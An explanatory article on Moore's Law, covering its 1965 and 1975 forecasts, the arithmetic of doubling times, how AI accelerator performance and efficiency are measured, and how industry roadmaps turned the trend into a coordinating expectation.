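# Moore's Law as an industry expectation, and its use in forecasting the efficiency of AI chips

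## Doubling times, chip measures and the difference between a trend and a law

Moore's Law is the expectation that the number of transistors on a computer chip will double about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. He published the first version of the forecast in a trade magazine in 1965. Chipmakers came to plan and invest by it, at first informally and then through roadmaps, which are published schedules of technical targets by year. The economist Kenneth Flamm therefore says the prediction became a coordination mechanism. A shared forecast like this is an organising expectation, because firms act on it and so help bring about what it predicts.

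Despite its name, Moore's Law describes a doubling that no theorem or law of physics guarantees. Writers have used the name for several different quantities, and have applied the idea of a fixed doubling time to the processors that train and run AI systems. Judging any of these claims takes some knowledge of how chips work and a little arithmetic.

### Transistors, chips and manufacturing generations

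A transistor is a switch that an electrical signal turns on and off. Computers use transistors to calculate and store data. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors and the wiring between them on one piece of silicon. Before chips, workers wired separate parts together by hand. The first silicon integrated circuit, which Fairchild announced in 1961, had four transistors, according to lithography specialist Chris Mack's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* in IEEE Spectrum. NVIDIA's AI processor Rubin, which went into production in 2026, has 336 billion by the company's count.

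Factories make chips on thin, round slices of silicon called wafers. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS, gives their typical diameter as 300 millimetres. Factories cut each wafer into small rectangles called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield.

A manufacturing generation, or node, is a set of production methods that usually fits more transistors into the same area than the previous set. The industry names nodes by length, such as 28 or 7 nanometres. The number was once the length of the transistor's gate, the part that controls the current. Around 2000, engineers began to raise density in other ways, but the industry kept reducing the number for each new node. As a result, 7-nanometre transistors have 15-nanometre gates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*. Intel acknowledges the mismatch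 in *Redefining Compute Through Process and Packaging*. A doubling time calculated from node names would therefore measure very little.

### What an AI chip's data sheet measures

Graphics processing units (GPUs) were originally designed to draw images. They carry out the same instruction on many pieces of data at once, which also suits neural networks because they mostly multiply matrices. In 2017 NVIDIA added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. The first version handled four-by-four blocks and completed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The term AI chip, or accelerator, covers both these GPUs and chips designed for this arithmetic from the start, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*).

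The usual measure of speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A chip has no single speed, however, because the figure depends on the number format: how many bits represent each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP16 uses 16 and FP4 only four. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The research group Epoch AI lists these figures for one widely used chip, the 40-gigabyte version of NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020:

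| Measure | NVIDIA A100 |
|---|---|
| FP64 speed, ordinary cores | 9.7 trillion FLOP/s |
| FP32 speed, ordinary cores | 19 trillion FLOP/s |
| FP16 speed, ordinary cores | 78 trillion FLOP/s |
| FP16 speed, tensor cores | 310 trillion FLOP/s |
| Speed with 8-bit whole numbers | 620 trillion operations per second |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 trillion bytes per second |
| Rated power | 400 watts |
| Release price | $15,000 |
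| Transistors | 54.2 billion |

The fastest of these speeds is 64 times the slowest. Counting bit-operations per second, which are operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, can remove the number format from the comparison. The A100's 310 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its 620 trillion 8-bit operations per second both come to about 5,000 trillion bit-operations per second, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic does not count as progress.

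Some chips can also skip zeros when the data contain them in a fixed pattern (at least two in every group of four values). This feature, called sparsity support, can double the advertised speed. For a single Rubin GPU, NVIDIA lists 50 quadrillion FLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity and 35 quadrillion without it. The same chip reaches 4 quadrillion in FP16 and 0.033 quadrillion in FP64.

All of these are peak figures, the speeds on the data sheet. Delivered performance, the speed a real workload gets, is often lower. A common reason is limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data to and from its memory. When data arrive too slowly, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. NVIDIA describes the stage in which a language model generates text as limited by memory.

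Rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), is the heat output that a chip's cooling has to handle. Analysts use it as an imperfect stand-in for electricity use. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook estimate that rated power is often about two-thirds of peak draw. Energy efficiency is speed divided by rated power. For the A100's FP16 tensor cores, 310 trillion FLOP/s divided by 400 watts is about 780 billion FLOP/s per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is also the number of operations per joule. Performance per dollar is speed divided by price, which for the A100 is about 21 billion FLOP/s per dollar at the release price. Epoch AI's listed prices leave out bulk discounts, so large buyers may have paid less.

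### The arithmetic of doubling

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double if it keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. With t for the years elapsed and T for the doubling time in years:

quantity = start × 2^(t/T)

annual growth = 2^(1/T) − 1

Three doubling times recur in discussions of Moore's Law. Over a decade they lead to very different places:

| Doubling time | Annual growth | Growth over ten years |
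|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100 times |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over any given period. Over ten years, a measure that doubles every two years grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold (32 × 32). A modest disagreement about the doubling time therefore leads to a large disagreement about what chips will be like in ten years.

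The formula can also be rearranged to find a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor of R in t years, its doubling time is t divided by the base-2 logarithm of R. The A100 and Rubin are about six years apart. Rubin's headline FP4 figure is about 160 times the A100's FP16 tensor speed, which implies a doubling every ten months. When both chips are measured in FP16 without sparsity, the gain is about 13 times, which implies a doubling every 20 months. The first doubling time is shorter because it includes gains from using numbers with fewer bits and favourable data, as well as from faster hardware.

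Researchers normally fit a line through many chips, because a trend based on only two is unreliable. If a quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line. With natural logarithms and time in years, a slope of β means annual growth of e^β − 1 and a doubling time of ln 2/β. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted such lines to the best NVIDIA datacenter GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that FP16 speed grew by 68.7% a year, doubling every 1.32 years.

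The slope and the growth rate are easy to confuse. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, fitted a trend to 43 memory chips and reported an improvement of 31% a year, or a doubling about every 26 months. At a compound rate of 31% a year, doubling takes nearly 31 months. The two figures roughly agree only if 0.31 is the slope β, in which case annual growth was about 36%.

A fitted rate is also an average, and the underlying progress may have been uneven. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. But it grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. A trend fitted to the first 18 months alone would have implied a doubling time of about 12 years.

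### How ratios grow

Energy efficiency and performance per dollar are ratios, and their doubling times follow from those of their parts. Dividing one exponential by another subtracts the exponents:

1/T(per watt) = 1/T(speed) − 1/T(power)

Performance per dollar uses price in place of power. If price doubles as fast as speed, a dollar buys no more computing than before. If price doubles faster, the calculated doubling time is negative, and its size is the time performance per dollar takes to halve.

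The figures that Del Sozzo and colleagues report for the top GPUs can be used to check the rule. FP16 speed doubled every 1.32 years and rated power every 8.45, so the rule gives 0.758 − 0.118 = 0.640 doublings of energy efficiency a year, or one every 1.56 years. Their direct fit gives 1.57 years. Prices doubled every 3.39 years, so FP16 speed per dollar doubled about every 2.2 years. Memory bandwidth doubled every 2.68 years, only slightly faster than prices, so bandwidth per dollar takes almost 13 years to double. This matches its measured growth of 5.6% a year.

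The rule holds only when all the trends describe the same chips in the same format. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the doubling time for energy efficiency at 2 years, while Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives 2.3 years for speed. Rated power was rising, but combining these figures would imply that it was falling by 3 or 4% a year. The first trend covers leading GPUs and TPUs in the tensor format, while the second covers machine-learning hardware more broadly and treats the gains from tensor cores as additional. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't give the power trend for any actual set of chips.

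### Several quantities under one name

Moore (1995) observed in *Lithography and the future of Moore's law* that "Moore's Law" had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In popular use it covers at least five quantities: transistors per chip, cost per transistor, speed, energy efficiency and performance per dollar. For decades these improved together, largely because smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power. But any one of them can stall while another doubles.

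Intel's 486 processor doubled in speed in two years through better design alone. Mollick notes that the 1989 model ran 20 million instructions per second and the 1991 model 41 million, with the same number of transistors.

Milind Shah of Google found that the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation of 2012 and then stayed flat, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Chips still kept gaining transistors. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, has also been flat for over a decade. Two measures can even move in opposite directions on the same product line. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP64 speed of NVIDIA's top GPUs peaked in 2022 and then declined, while FP16 speed kept rising.

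Even the doubling time for transistors per chip depends on what counts as a chip. The A100 is a single die, whereas Rubin joins two large dies in one package. Between the two products, the number of transistors doubled about every 2.3 years per package but about every 3.7 years per die, assuming that Rubin's transistors are split evenly between its dies. People who say Moore's Law is dead and people who say it is healthy may therefore both be right, because they may be referring to different quantities.

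### Theorem, physical law, regularity and target

The word "law" also blurs what kind of claim is at stake, and with it what would count as breaking the claim.

A theorem is proved from stated premises. The ratio rule above is a very small theorem, so only a mistake in its proof could overturn it. The mismatched Epoch AI figures do not contradict it, because they do not meet its premise that the trends describe the same chips.

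Physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, describe how matter and energy behave regardless of what anyone believes or pays for. A single confirmed, repeatable exception would disprove such a law, or at least narrow the conditions under which it holds.

An empirical regularity is a pattern in data, with no proof that it must continue. Mollick's trend for memory chips accounted for 76% of the variation in the data, and the rest was scatter around the line. It takes a long run of chips below the line, rather than one slow product, to break such a regularity. To distinguish a break from scatter, a forecaster has to fix the quantity, the set of chips, the rate and the tolerated error in advance. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, gives a cautionary example from his own forecasting. In 1975 he wrote that wafers had grown about as fast as dies and could be expected to keep growing, and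 a colleague later pointed out that the trend implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. The large wafers Moore admired three decades after the forecast measured 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches.

A target is something people intend to achieve. It is neither true nor false, so a firm that misses a target does not refute it, though the miss may refute a prediction that the firm would succeed. People can revise a target at any time, and it ends when they stop working towards it.

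Moore's Law has been both a regularity and a target, and observers disagree about how much of it comes from nature. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, by the historian Cyrus Mody, sets out two opposing views. The writer Kevin Kelly holds that the trend is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps little to slow it down. The historian David Brock compares it to legislation, saying that the industry's leading institutions agreed to maintain the pace because toolmakers, materials suppliers and chipmakers all needed to know years ahead what to aim for. Mody himself thinks it most resembles the laws of economics, which arise from collective behaviour under material constraints.

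Moore's account is evidence against Kelly's view. Moore said that the industry introduced a new manufacturing generation about every three years until companies recognised that pace and moved to every two years to get ahead of their competitors. Companies changed the trend because they knew about it, which does not happen with a law of physics. Materials still limit what engineers can build, but they do not determine how often a new generation appears. Mody adds that without a market for microprocessors, firms would have neither the capital nor the incentive to continue.

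This makes the historical record harder to use as evidence. When firms plan their products around a trend line, a close fit partly reflects their own effort, and is less useful for predicting what would happen if they slowed their spending or planned around something else. Moore also changed the rate in 1975, from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years. Mollick argues that such changes made a series of different laws look like a single accurate one. Adopting a slower target does not change the fact that annual doubling broke down as a regularity in the 1970s.

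## 1965 to 1975: Moore's cost forecast and its revision

In 1965 the trade magazine Electronics asked Gordon Moore to predict the next ten years of semiconductor components. Integrated circuits were a few years old, and the military bought most of them, because a circuit on a chip still cost much more than the same circuit built from separate parts. Moore later recalled that the main message of his article was that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to build electronics.

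Other forecasts from the time varied widely. On a 1964 panel of industry executives, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year within about a decade. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore combined the three forecasts and found that the industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. Knowles's forecast came true, although Moore and his colleagues had thought it ridiculous. Moore had thought Haggerty's the most perceptive, but it turned out to be far too low.

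### Why cost per component has a minimum

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that adding components (transistors, resistors, diodes or capacitors) to a chip lowers the cost of each one, but only up to a point. For simple circuits, the piece of silicon and its package cost about the same however many components they hold, so doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But every extra component is another place for a defect, and a single defect can ruin the chip. Beyond a certain size, the cost of scrapped chips outweighs the saving.

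If a chip with n components costs C to make and a share Y(n) of such chips work, then:

cost per component = C / (n × Y(n))

A made-up example shows the shape of the curve. It assumes that each chip costs $10 to make and that each component independently has a 2% chance of being faulty. The share of n-component chips that work is then 0.98^n. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a 1% chance of a fault.

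| Components per chip | Working chips, 2% faults | Cost per component | Working chips, 1% faults | Cost per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | $1.22 | 90% | $1.11 |
| 50 | 36% | $0.55 | 61% | $0.33 |
| 100 | 13% | $0.75 | 37% | $0.27 |
| 200 | 2% | $2.84 | 13% | $0.37 |

When 2% of components are faulty, the cost per component is lowest on a chip that holds about 50 of them. Halving the fault rate raises that number to about 100 and halves the lowest cost per component. Better manufacturing therefore makes components cheaper and larger chips the economical choice.

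Critics of integrated circuits estimated a circuit's yield by multiplying the yields of its transistors. Manufacturers were getting yields of 10 to 20% on single transistors, and if each transistor has a 20% chance of working, a circuit with eight of them will work about three times in a million. Moore replied in the 1965 article that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable to those of single devices, which would be impossible if each transistor failed independently at that rate. He saw no fundamental obstacle to yields of 100%. Packaging cost so much more than the silicon that companies had little reason to improve yields further, but they could do so through engineering effort alone.

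Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest in chips with about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965. The chip with the lowest cost per component would therefore hold 20 times as many components in 1970 as in 1965 and cost about twice as much to make.

### From five points to 65,000 components

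Moore plotted the component counts of actual devices to extend the forecast to 1975, but his graph did not name them. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* identifies them as Fairchild products, drawing on research by David Laws of the Computer History Museum. The device listed for 1963 is Laws's best candidate, because its 18 components match the point on the graph.

| Year | Device | Components | Yearly doubling from 1959 |
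|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Three-input logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register (probable) | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 64 |

A line fitted to the logarithms of these counts rises by almost exactly one doubling a year, with or without the 1959 transistor. Moore extended the line ten years, from 64 components in 1965 to 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 in 1975, and rounded the result to 65,000. Starting from the counter's actual 58 components would have given about 59,000, and starting from the cost minimum of 50, about 51,000. Moore said in 1995 that he had not expected much precision.

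The cost estimates pointed to slightly slower growth than yearly doubling. Going from 50 components to 1,000 in five years means doubling about every 14 months, whereas yearly doubling would have reached 1,600. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Moore had combined two separate arguments, one about the cheapest size of chip and one about the chips that companies were making. Moore treated them as equivalent because costs rise steeply beyond the cheapest size, so the most complex chip on sale would not be much larger than that. In the example above, with 2% faults, a chip four times the cheapest size costs about five times as much per component.

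Moore also checked that such a chip could be built. Manufacturing tolerances in 1965 already allowed 500 components per linear inch, or 250,000 per square inch. At that density, 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were already an inch or more across.

According to Tuomi, the forecast treated design costs as negligible and demand as unlimited, but both soon mattered. Moore wrote in 1979 that between 1965 and 1968 the industry had been unable to produce chips as complex as its manufacturing methods allowed. Packages had too few connections, and complex circuits tended to be so specialised that each sold in small numbers. He remembered discussions about how to make several hundred new types of part every week, in batches of perhaps 10 to 100. Calculators and memory chips solved the problem. Memory chips were easy to design, and one design could serve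 many customers, so companies could afford to make them as complex as possible.

### Where the growth had come from

Moore, by then at Intel, returned to the forecast at an engineering conference in 1975. He now plotted the most complex chips available instead of the cheapest size, a change that Tuomi says he did not announce. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year and divided the growth since 1959 among three sources.

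Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and their lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Since density rises with the inverse square of line width, Moore estimated that the finer lines had raised density about 32-fold over the whole period. Together the two changes explained a 640-fold increase, but yearly doubling for 16 years required one of about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Engineers had reduced the share of the chip's area taken up by wiring and by the gaps that isolated components, and had made the components themselves more compact.

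The factors multiply, so their doublings add up:

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverer devices and circuits | about 100 | 6.7 | 42% |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16.0 | 100% |

Moore then asked whether each source could continue. He expected chips to keep growing, because the defects that limited their size were not fundamental and companies could reduce them as long as that was profitable. He also expected lines to keep getting finer. Engineers had already made individual devices smaller than a micrometre, and he foresaw no basic problem until lines and spaces were about a micrometre wide. That left room for at least as much improvement as in the previous 15 years.

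Moore thought that cleverness, by contrast, could contribute at most two more doublings, or a factor of four, after contributing nearly seven doublings already. The most complex chip on his graph was a memory made from a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores data as packets of charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. A CCD needs no contacts to the components inside the array, so the electrodes can be as close together as manufacturing allows, leaving almost no wasted space to remove.

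Moore therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. He deliberately rounded the contribution of cleverness to half of past progress, so losing it would halve the rate of one doubling a year. In 1995 he said that the other two sources had really contributed "more like 60 percent", which agrees with the table, where they account for 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months.

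Tuomi objects that Moore's calculation does not match the chip. The CCD memory held 16,384 bits, and Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, but his calculation assumed about 64,000. Correcting this would reduce the contribution of cleverness from about 100-fold to about 50-fold. It would not change the estimates for chip area and line width, so it has little effect on the forecast of what would happen once cleverness stopped contributing.

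The same discrepancy means the 1965 forecast missed slightly. A chip with 32,000 components in 1975 was one doubling short of the predicted 65,000, or a year behind after ten years. Tuomi's other, more serious complaint is that Moore had predicted the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and the CCD memory probably was not that chip. Intel stopped making it within months, and Intel's 8080 microprocessor, from the same period, had only 4,500 transistors. The predicted growth rate was therefore about right for the most complex chips, but the 1975 data did not test it for those with the lowest cost per component.

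### The memory chips that failed

Moore's reasoning implied that growth would slow soon after 1975, but his published forecast delayed the slowdown by about five years because, as he wrote in 2006, he "knew too much" about what Intel was developing. The 16-kilobit CCD memory was already on the market, a 64-kilobit version was almost ready to announce, and engineers were working on a 256-kilobit one. Each step quadrupled capacity, which equaled two years' growth at the old rate. Moore thought these products would keep the industry doubling every year for a while.

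Intel never sold the larger CCD memories. Engineers found that memory chips occasionally lost bits at random and traced the errors to alpha particles from the packaging material. A particle passing through the silicon frees enough charge to erase a stored bit. DRAM chips had the same problem, but CCDs were especially sensitive, for the same reason that they work well as image sensors. Intel found its CCDs very useful for studying the fault in DRAM but gave up on them as products. According to Tuomi, Intel's first 64-kilobit device came out in 1979. Capacity had taken four years to quadruple, which matches the two-year doubling that Moore had expected to begin later.

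The forecast was right about the later growth rate but too high on the number of components. Five more years of yearly doubling would have multiplied that number by 32, whereas doubling every two years multiplied it by about 5.7, so by 1980 the forecast was too high by a factor of about 5.7 as well. The predicted and actual numbers then grew at the same rate, so chips reached each predicted level about five years late.

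Moore said in 1995 that he should have trusted his own calculation, starting at 32,000 components and immediately applying the combined rate for chip area and line width. Doubling every 21 months from 1975 gives about 1.9 million components by 1985. By around that time Intel had developed a one-megabit DRAM with roughly two million components, if each bit counts as a transistor and a capacitor, which suggests that the forecast would have been close. Extending the old yearly doubling would have predicted over 33 million.

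The graph showed no sign of this slowdown, since its points had followed yearly doubling fairly closely for 16 years. Moore anticipated it by asking which sources of growth could be repeated. Engineers could keep making lines finer, at least for some decades, but they could fill the wasted space on a chip only once. A forecaster who looks only at the total cannot tell these two kinds of gain apart. Moore's mistake about timing also shows that inside knowledge can mislead a forecaster. He gave a few unreleased products more weight than a calculation based on 16 years of data, and those products shared a flaw that nobody had yet found.

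### Where 18 months came from

Moore first forecast a doubling every year, then every two years. The best-known version of Moore's Law, a doubling every 18 months, came from a colleague of his at Intel. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* identifies the colleague as the executive David House, dates the version to around 1975 and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it. Tuomi cites Moore's explanation that the colleague had combined the two-year doubling of components with rising clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor completes per second.

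The 18-month figure therefore described processor performance. Doubling every 18 months is 0.67 doublings a year. If performance is proportional to the number of transistors multiplied by clock frequency, transistor counts contribute 0.5 of these by doubling every two years. Clock frequency has to contribute the other 0.17, which means doubling every six years. This is only a rough guide, because processors differ in how much work they do per cycle. Intel's early 8088 averaged 12 cycles per instruction, while processors around 2000 could complete several instructions in one cycle.

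Writers soon applied the 18-month figure to transistor counts, where it did not fit. Tuomi calculates that if transistor numbers had doubled every 18 months from the 2,250 on Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, a chip in 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than the Pentium 4's 42 million. Doubling every two years would have overshot by only about 10 million. Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, found the error in a physics magazine's chart of Intel processors. The caption described growth by "a factor of four every three years", or a doubling every 18 months, but the plotted line doubled about every 26 months.

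In April 2002, Intel still claimed on its website that Moore's original paper had predicted a doubling every 18 months, although Moore had told an interviewer in 2000, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." The 2001 edition of the industry's international roadmap also defined Moore's Law as a doubling of components every 18 months, but its near-term forecasts for microprocessors assumed that doubling would take three years.

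## 1976 to 2016: how the forecast became the chip industry's timetable

Moore told Mollick 30 years later that when he revised his forecast in 1975, he did not think anybody was planning a business around it. By the 1990s, American chipmakers were publishing schedules that ran 15 years ahead, and their suppliers were designing machines to meet the dates. Chipmakers needed these dates because a new generation of chips depends on many companies finishing new products at about the same time.

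### Why suppliers need a shared date

Each manufacturing generation needs lithography machines that can print a finer circuit pattern on the wafer, and light-sensitive chemicals that can hold that pattern. It also needs new masks, etching machines, inspection tools and design software. Different companies make these things, and each has to start work years before its first sale. A company whose lithography machine is ready before the chemicals earns nothing from it until they are ready too.

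Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum why this problem grew. Fairchild and Intel did little basic research and kept their researchers close to the factory floor to turn results into products within months. Intel left long-range research to companies such as IBM and RCA. As other chipmakers copied Intel, that research moved to toolmakers, universities, consortia and governments, which depended on one another but could not fully see one another's plans.

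A made-up example shows what a shared date can do. Suppose that five suppliers each make one essential part of the next generation, and each can aim to finish in two years or three. Chipmakers cannot start until they have all five parts. One of the suppliers estimates its profit as follows:

| This supplier's choice | The other four are ready in two years | At least one of them takes three |
|---|---|---|
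| Aim for two years | $40 million | −$10 million |
| Aim for three years | $10 million | $30 million |

A supplier that finishes early has paid extra for speed and then waits a year for its revenue. A supplier that is the only late one holds up everybody else and loses future orders. If p is the probability that the other four will all be ready in two years, aiming for two years pays better when:

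40p − 10(1 − p) > 10p + 30(1 − p)

The supplier should therefore aim for two years only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. If it is 85% confident in each of the other four, and their delays are independent, then p is 0.85^4, or about 52%, and the supplier should aim for three years. At 90% confidence, p is about 66%, and the supplier should aim for two. The other suppliers face the same choice, so a little doubt can slow the whole industry even when every firm could have managed the faster schedule.

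A published date raises that confidence without anyone having to enforce it, because each supplier knows that the others have seen it and have the same reason to meet it. A published three-year schedule would be just as stable, since a supplier that expects the others to take three years loses money by hurrying. But a published date does not help if one supplier cannot solve its technical problem in time, and the other four then lose $10 million each because they relied on it.

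### Competition with Japan

Before the industry had roadmaps, competition in memory chips helped set the pace. In Mollick's history, American companies dominated the DRAM market until the late 1970s. Few firms could make each new generation, so if they had trouble, the whole generation came late and none of them lost much.

From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government and five electronics companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba) ran a joint research programme, with the government paying about 40% of the cost. The programme concentrated on manufacturing, which suited DRAM because customers choose it mainly on price and quality.

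When designing 64-kilobit memory chips, most American manufacturers tried to introduce techniques they would need for the 256-kilobit generation, and met unexpected problems. Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. The cost of a memory chip fell quickly as production grew, so latecomers had high costs just as prices were dropping. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up, but only by redesigning their chips at enormous expense.

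Mollick concludes that international competition hurt companies that moved too slowly or attempted too much at once. This kept DRAM doubling about every 26 months. The competition also pushed American rivals to cooperate. In 1987 fourteen of them founded SEMATECH, a research consortium partly funded by the US government, and it soon focused on strengthening American toolmakers.

### The roadmaps and their changing dates

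In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, brought together companies, universities and government laboratories to write a national roadmap. Moore chaired the committee in charge. The association published new editions in 1994 and 1997, then invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join. The first full edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors followed in 1999.

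A roadmap consisted mostly of tables, with years across the top and technical requirements down the side. Its engineers started from the chip density that the trend implied for a given year. They then worked out how fine the lines would have to be, how few defects a wafer could have and how accurately a machine would have to align one layer with the next. The international editions coloured each requirement by how close the industry was to meeting it. Red meant that nobody knew how to meet the requirement in manufacturing, and engineers used the term "red brick wall" for the years in which red filled the tables. The tables showed toolmakers what chipmakers would want in ten years and which problems had no solution yet.

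Each generation normally reduced line widths to about 70% of their previous size, which halves the area of a transistor and so doubles density. The pace of Moore's Law therefore depended on the time between generations. Successive editions kept bringing the same generations forward:

| Edition | 130-nanometre generation | Next generation (100 or 90 nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2004 | 2007 |
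| 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
| 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
| 2001 | 2001 | 2004 |

Intel began selling 130-nanometre processors in 2001, three years ahead of the 1994 schedule. It had introduced its last few generations about two years apart, yet all four editions of the schedule allowed three years for the next one. If density doubles with each generation, it grows 64-fold over 12 years on a two-year cycle, compared with 16-fold on a three-year cycle.

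Chips arrived before the dates published in the roadmaps, so the roadmaps were not simply self-fulfilling. Chipmakers and suppliers used the dates differently. Suppliers needed to finish at the same time, but each chipmaker gained by finishing before its rivals, so chipmakers tried to beat the published dates. Later editions recorded the faster pace, and suppliers planned around it.

The last edition of the international roadmap, published in 2016, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021 because further shrinking would no longer be worth the cost. The American association ended its sponsorship, and the engineering society IEEE took over a successor with a broader scope. By then there were far fewer companies to coordinate. The number making the most advanced logic chips had fallen from about 20 in 2001 to four in 2016, few enough to deal with their suppliers directly. In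 2012, for example, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC bought shares in ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and agreed to pay for part of its research.

### Rival explanations of the steady pace

Scholars disagree about how much of this history the expectation itself explains. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, objects to economists who describe trends like Moore's Law as "natural trajectories". A technology improves only while people keep working on it. What they try to achieve depends partly on what they expect others to achieve, so a trend can persist because people believe it will.

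MacKenzie's main evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, their designers broadly agreed that speeds would rise about tenfold every five years, which is a doubling every 18 months. The ETA10's designer told MacKenzie he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. Faster chips would make it about four times as fast, so he added enough parallel processors to provide the remaining factor of 2.5.

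The forecast also limited what designers attempted. Aiming higher raised both the risk of failure and the price of the machine, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. Designers and their managers used the expected rate to judge what was realistic. MacKenzie calls such a trend an institution, meaning it continues because people have an interest in it and build it into their routines. But he had found almost no research on what drove Moore's Law itself, so he was extending to chips an argument he had tested on other machines.

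Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, described the law similarly in 2002, calling it "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into" (Laws, 2015, *Moore's Law@50*). Moore avoided the name for years and grew comfortable with it only once the law was almost driving the industry (Bits&Chips, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). Mody adds that even chief executives feel locked into the pace, because they believe their competitors and partners are locked in too. He borrows MacKenzie's description of economics as "an engine, not a camera" to say that the forecast helps produce the behaviour it describes.

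Mollick accepts that Moore's Law became self-fulfilling but doubts that companies were always trying to meet the same prediction, because the law's meaning kept changing even after 1975. By the early 1980s it described DRAM density, and later it also covered the transistor counts and speeds of processors.

Mollick also traces part of the law's reputation to two articles that Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, published in 1977. Noyce reprinted Moore's 1975 graph but dropped the word "complex" from its description. Moore had left out the chips of 1965 to 1968 because none came close to the limit, so readers of Noyce's version saw a smooth trend for all integrated circuits. A company that adopted the law as a target was therefore relying on a record that looked more regular than it was.

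The historian Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for managing innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They then set up the roadmaps to control the direction and timing of everyone's work. Lécuyer credits their management of the roadmaps with helping Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

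There is good evidence for the sales motive from the start, since the 1965 article began, according to Laws, as an internal Fairchild document meant to encourage customers to use the most advanced chips in their new computers. But Moore believed that nobody was planning around the 1975 forecast, which suggests that he was not yet using it to coordinate the industry. Lécuyer's explanation fits the 1990s better, when Moore helped to start the roadmaps and Intel beat their dates. It also gives reason to doubt that the timetable was neutral, since Intel gained most from a fast pace and had a large part in setting it.

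Other companies also accepted the dates as binding, which Intel's influence does not explain. In *Promising technology*, the sociologist Van Lente (1993) argues that promises about a technology turn into requirements, an idea he developed further with Arie Rip. Borup and Konrad (2004) describe how this happens in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*. People turn a vague promise into specifications for what the technology would have to do, then use those specifications to justify funding a project. The project's results lead to new promises and requirements.

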